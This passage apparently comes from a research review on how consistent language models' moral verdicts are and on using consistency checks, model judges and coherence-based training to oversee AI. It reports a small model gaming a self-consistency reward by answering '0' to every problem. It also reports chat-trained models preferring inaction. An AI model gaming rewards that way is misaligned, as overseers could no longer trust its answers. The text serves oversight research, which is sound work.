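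Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for this "yes–no bias" and for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the first of the paper's four studies compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

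404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

Two further studies used logically equivalent versions of dilemmas, including everyday conflicts modelled on AITA posts. On the everyday conflicts, people were more stable than the four models. Switching between a question and its opposite produced an average yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

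The last study looked for the cause of both biases. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, while the version without chat training did not. Training a model to be a useful chatbot may therefore make it less consistent in this respect.

### Omission bias in newer models

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias on more models, using 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die quickly in the second.

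The table shows five of the models. In the last column, the model chose the same outcome in both versions.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

A model can have a low omission bias and still be inconsistent. Grok answered "no" to both questions less often than Claude, but it also chose the same outcome across the two questions less often, because it frequently answered "yes" to both. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a more extreme case, answering "no" to both 6.3% of the time and "yes" to both 22.7% of the time.

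Larger models were more consistent in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared. The share of pairs with the same outcome rose from 44.0% to 65.6% for Gemma 3, from 45.9% to 84.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 64.2% to 82.1% for Qwen3.5. This supports the view that more capable models are more consistent, although training may also have differed between the sizes.

Asking eight models to think step by step cut the average rate of "no" to both from 30.0% to 14.0%, but raised the rate of "yes" to both from 6.2% to 14.3%. The net gain in consistency was therefore about half the size of the drop in "no" to both.

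These rates overstate how often the problem arises on moral dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which AI personas representing five moral theories disagreed. The five models in the table answered "no" to both in 16.6% of pairs on average on the final set, compared with 7.5% on a random sample of the unfiltered scenarios.

The test also can't distinguish omission bias from a habit of saying "no", because "no" always means doing nothing. Answering "no" to both isn't always a mistake, either. Someone who thinks causing a death is morally different from allowing one could refuse to order the killing and also decline to prevent it.

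### Which part of the question changes the answer

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several causes that such tests combine. The study covers ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, at various reasoning settings, with 20 established moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, with either "yes" or "no" listed first. For each order, the gap is the probability of favouring the course when that requires answering "yes", minus the probability when it requires "no". An unbiased model has a gap of zero. Two effects follow from the gaps:

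word effect = (gap with "yes" first + gap with "no" first) ÷ 2

position effect = (gap with "yes" first − gap with "no" first) ÷ 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a gap of −0.91 with "yes" first, the largest in the study. Its word effect was −0.70 and its position effect −0.21, meaning it favored the word "no" and whichever answer came second. These effects imply a gap of −0.49 with "no" first. Some of the model's answers were unusable, so these figures are based on incomplete data. With reasoning on, the gap shrank by 0.70.

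GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its gap without reasoning was only −0.08, so it would pass a test that only reverses the question. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, varying their order and which verdict each stood for. Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.58). It tended to say that it approved when asked about approval and that it opposed when asked about opposition. A bias towards the word "no" had probably hidden this preference in the yes-or-no format.

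More reasoning reduced Luna's preference to 0.22, while the original gap stayed at about −0.08. That gap alone would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

Huang reports at least one bias in every configuration. Some of the smaller biases could be due to chance, because Huang made several estimates per configuration without correcting for multiple comparisons, but the largest are far too big for that.

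Easy questions can hide all of these biases. Huang models the probability that a model favours a course as

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where θ is how strongly the model favours the course on separate rating scales (from −1 to 1), *m* is how far the form of the question shifts it, and *s* is how gradually its answers change as θ rises. Take a model with *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2. On a dilemma where it has no preference (θ = 0), reversing the form changes the probability from 82% to 18%. On one where it has a strong preference (θ = 0.9), the change is only from 99.8% to 95%. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test made up of dilemmas like the second would show almost perfect consistency.

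Gemini 3 Flash, which Madur tested, may be such a case. It showed little average bias in the yes-or-no format, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it. Huang's fitted curves suggest large word and position effects that mostly stay hidden.

Huang's remedy is to let models state a decision in their own words and have a second model classify it. About 97.5% of the replies contained a clear decision, and two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings. This worked because the prompt asked models to choose between two described courses of action. The test on AITA posts didn't offer such a choice, and removing the verdict labels there changed many verdicts.

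### Irrelevant stories and pictures

A model can also change its verdict when something irrelevant comes before the same question. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They placed the texts before scenarios from three moral benchmarks and measured how the probability of each answer changed in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1.

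Across the models, the average shift ranged from 10 to 21 percentage points on ambiguous dilemmas and from 6 to 48 points on short everyday situations. Even where one option was clearly better, unpleasant texts lowered Llama's probability of choosing it by 30 points on average. A change in probability doesn't always change the verdict, though, since a model that goes from 95% to 65% still favours the same option.

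The unpleasantness of the texts explains only part of Llama's drop. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the better option by at most 9 points in any model, so adding a neutral text must have lowered it by about 20 points for Llama. Tone clearly mattered for Gemma's judgments of everyday situations, where unpleasant texts raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 points compared with no text and 53 points compared with neutral texts.

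Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce its effect, and for Gemma and Llama it increased the effect. The shifts were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the main tests. Shaw and colleagues found only a weak tendency for larger models to be less sensitive, with exceptions in some model families. So it is unclear how far these results apply to the models that scored nine or ten out of ten on Madur's paraphrases.

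## What a consistency check can tell an overseer

People who oversee a model may have to rely on answers that nobody can check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions instead. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, an overseer can tell before the tournament that at least one forecast must be wrong, because no team can win without getting through its group.

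### Proving an error without an answer key

A consistency check needs a rule that the true answers to several questions must satisfy, but the overseer doesn't need to know those answers. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is false, though the check doesn't show which. Answers that obey the rule may still all be false.

Fluri and colleagues applied a consistency check to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 random positions like this, the rating changed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of them and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions. When two equivalent positions get ratings 0.5 apart, at least one rating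 is off by 0.25 or more.

Such failures become harder to find as a program improves. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for positions likely to cause contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model just because it passes simple checks.

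### Forecasts and their outcomes

A contradiction proves that a model has made an error, but an overseer may also want to know whether models with fewer contradictions are more accurate. Forecasting is a good way to test this because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten kinds of check to test forecasters built on eight language models. They measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

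The table gives correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive figure means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
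| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Overall, then, consistency correlated fairly well with accuracy, but the paraphrase check, which is closest to the usual moral tests, had little relation to accuracy on the news questions.

The conditional check may work better because it is harder to pass without a coherent picture of the world. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the paraphrase and negation checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

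Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation, but probably not all of it. The error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. If consistency were related to accuracy only through the ability that MMLU measures, it could not correlate with the Brier score more strongly than MMLU does, but all four combined figures are higher. However, the study covers few forecasters, and MMLU is a rough measure of ability.

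Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between related questions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues similarly improved GPT-4's results on one check but not another by prompting it to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, while large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

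How a contradiction is resolved seems to affect accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set can make them less accurate. They trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

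Simple consistency checks may no longer tell the leading forecasters apart. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two such checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other.

### What would have to hold for moral verdicts

A contradiction proves an error only if the question has one right answer. Fluri and colleagues assume that it does. That assumption is reasonable for a football tournament but, as pluralists would point out, not for every moral dilemma.

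The rule that links the questions must also be hard to dispute. Fluri and colleagues used such a rule for bail decisions, which usually have no agreed answer. Their rule was that a worse record should not help a suspect get bail. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions in which the record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the record was worse. An overseer can tell that at least one of the two decisions is wrong in each of these cases without knowing who deserves bail.

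Moral tests could use more rules of this kind. Suppose a model condemns a cashier for taking $50 from the till but excuses the cashier for taking $500 in the same circumstances. People who disagree about whether need can excuse theft would probably still agree that the larger theft is no easier to excuse. Such a rule compares two acts, so it avoids the question of whether two differently worded dilemmas are the same.

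Using consistency as a measure of accuracy would also require evidence that the two are related on moral questions. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but no later event settles whether a moral verdict was right. The closest substitute for accuracy is human agreement on questions that people can judge, and the seven-model comparison on Reddit dilemmas was too small to establish that consistency is related to it. If a larger comparison did establish a relation, an overseer would still have to assume that it holds on harder questions.

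For a consistency check to reveal errors, the errors must also tend to produce contradictions. A model that misjudges unrelated events in different ways will probably contradict itself somewhere, but one that always excuses the person telling the story can be wrong without contradicting itself.

### Reviewing the unsteady verdicts

Consistency can also help an overseer decide which verdicts to review. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 moral verdicts, of which 800 are steady.

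| Verdicts | Number | Match people | Don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 800 | 680 (85%) | 120 |
| Unsteady | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 200 |

A reviewer who checks the 200 unsteady verdicts finds 80 of the 200 mismatches, twice the 40 or so they would find in a random sample of the same size. Correcting all 80 raises agreement with people from 80% to 88%. The reviewer doesn't see the other 120 mismatches because the model gives those verdicts steadily.

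The overseer can estimate how many mismatches remain by also checking a random sample of the steady verdicts. A sample of 100 would contain about 15 mismatches, which would put the true rate between about 8% and 22%. This works only if people can judge the sampled questions. If they can't, the overseer knows to treat the 200 flagged verdicts with caution but learns nothing about the 120 mismatches among the steady ones.

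Real flags can work less well than this. The figures reported earlier for GPT-4.1 in the study by Ding imply that about 71% of its wrong answers to hard science questions were steady. Reviewing the 23% of questions whose answers were not steady would have found only about 29% of the errors, hardly better than reviewing the same number of questions chosen at random.

Making the model more consistent can also make the check flag fewer mismatches. Suppose further training makes half of the unsteady verdicts steady without changing the model's usual verdicts. The model still matches people on 80% of questions, but only 100 verdicts are now unsteady, and they contain 40 of the 200 mismatches. The consistency score has improved, but the number of unflagged mismatches has risen from 120 to 160.

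### When a model does the reviewing

Developers often use language models to score other models' answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent these judges are by giving five models the same judging tasks with the instructions worded in five ways. The tasks covered dialogue, summaries and factual answers, but no moral questions.

When the instructions stayed the same, a judge's repeated scores agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. When the instructions were reworded, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's main breakdown, though its text gives an overall figure of 0.24. Ten people who rated answers under the same rewordings had a kappa of 0.80. The human figure is less certain because Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was only 0.63, and the two measures are usually close.

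Rewording the judge's instructions can change which model appears to be best. When the judge scored four models' answers to reading questions, rewording changed a model's rank in 43.3% of comparisons, but on one set of dialogues the ranking never changed.

Subasic and colleagues also found some support for trusting steady judgments. They compared the judges' scores with human scores on three datasets. When they averaged the scores over the five wordings, the correlations were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. When they kept only the items on which more than half of the wordings produced the same score, the correlations rose to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. When they kept every item and used the average wherever there was no majority, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so the gain disappeared on two of the three datasets. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the unsteady judgments, which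 helps only if somebody else can handle them. There could be many, since only 58.7% of the items scored on more than two levels had a majority.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

If consistency is a sign of good judgment, training a model to be consistent may seem sensible. The simplest method is to reward it for agreeing with its own majority answer, as in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

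The easiest way to earn the full reward is to give the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes how a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to do this on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams were needed but gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to a problem about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned the full reward. With moral dilemmas, the equivalent would be a model that reasons carefully about each one and then always says that nobody is at fault.

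A model can also give varied answers across questions and still settle on the wrong answer to some of them. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that this kind of reward, like repeated voting, drives a model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. If a model excuses someone in 60% of its answers to a dilemma and most people blame that person, the reward would reduce its chance of agreeing with the majority from 40% to zero.

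Encouraging the model to explore less common answers only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if exploration treats all answers alike, it doesn't change which ones are more common. The right answer can keep appearing in the samples, but it can't overtake a wrong majority.

Defenders of the method point out that training on majority votes often works about as well as training on verified answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors have something in common across a batch of problems. Errors that push the model in different directions should therefore do little harm. A general habit of excusing the narrator would do more, because it would push the model the same way on many dilemmas.

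### Training on labels that fit together

A more sophisticated method looks for agreement between answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). It labels a set of statements true or false, without human labels, and looks for the labelling with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

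Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. In one example, a model labels the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labelling both true gives a high score because both fit the model's idea of harmlessness.

Predictability alone has the same weakness as majority voting, because identical labels are easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions prevents this by, for example, not allowing "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to both be labeled true. Without the penalty, the method almost always gave every item the same label on a test of helpful and harmless answers, but it rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

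Models trained on the coherent labels were nearly as accurate as models trained on correct ones, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% on mathematics and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA. When guessing an author's gender from a blog post, human annotators never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time, while models trained on coherent labels were right 79.7% of the time. Human supervision can therefore be consistent and still be less accurate than what a model has already learned.

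The method works only for concepts that are already prominent in what the model has learned. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems singled out the sun. They also say that people still need to check that a model interprets its instructions as intended.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral verdicts, using four models that had not been trained as chatbots. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. The gains were smaller on the utilitarian part, where both models reached 60%. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments from crowdworkers, all four models reached at least 81% and scored higher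 than their chatbot versions. Training on the coherent labels usually worked about as well as training on human ones.

This is the best evidence that greater coherence can bring a model's moral verdicts closer to people's. Some of the gain may come from learning the task, since models without chatbot training often do badly until they see examples. The Norm Bank benchmark also includes material from the other benchmark, ETHICS. More importantly, the study scored the labels against human judgments, and ETHICS leaves out disputed questions. The result therefore shows that models have learned common moral opinion, not that coherence would lead them to the right verdict where people disagree or are mistaken.

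*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of the method that fits this reading. It argues that coherence works because it favours answers that match what the model learned from its original training text. That text contains many correct solutions to mathematical problems, but on morals it mostly contains what people have said about right and wrong.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that label-free methods can pick up the wrong concept. When the task was to identify which public statements, including politicians', were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The paper did not test ICM, but it did test a related method that needs less compute. An earlier paper, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised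 techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues), found that this method labels data about as accurately as ICM.

In another test, which bears directly on moral verdicts, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and uncertain about the politics. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the arithmetic, where 50% would mean that a method was equally confident about both. Every label-free method stayed below 60%. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

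### Errors that models share

Comparing several models can reveal mistakes that one of them makes steadily, but not mistakes that they all share. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

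Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%, so comparing their answers would miss more than half of each model's errors.

Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose with accuracy on two general benchmarks. They compared only models from different developers, so shared ownership doesn't explain the trend. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with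 41%).

This measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a measure limited to wrong answers and ranked pairs of models almost identically. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and come from multiple-choice questions. Nobody has shown the same trend for moral verdicts, although leading models agreed with one another on ETHICS more often than human annotators did.

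Shared errors limit voting more than they limit using disagreement to flag possible mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the models disagreed in roughly nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong. An overseer could have seen that disagreement without an answer key.

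Disagreement flags so many of the errors partly because some of the 15 models are weak. Weak models sometimes get an answer right by luck, but they must also raise many false alarms. With fewer models, more errors can go unflagged. Ding found that all four GPT and Claude models in one comparison were wrong on six of 46 hard science questions. Goel and colleagues recommend adding consistency checks when models evaluate other models, since a contradiction can expose a mistake even if every model makes it.
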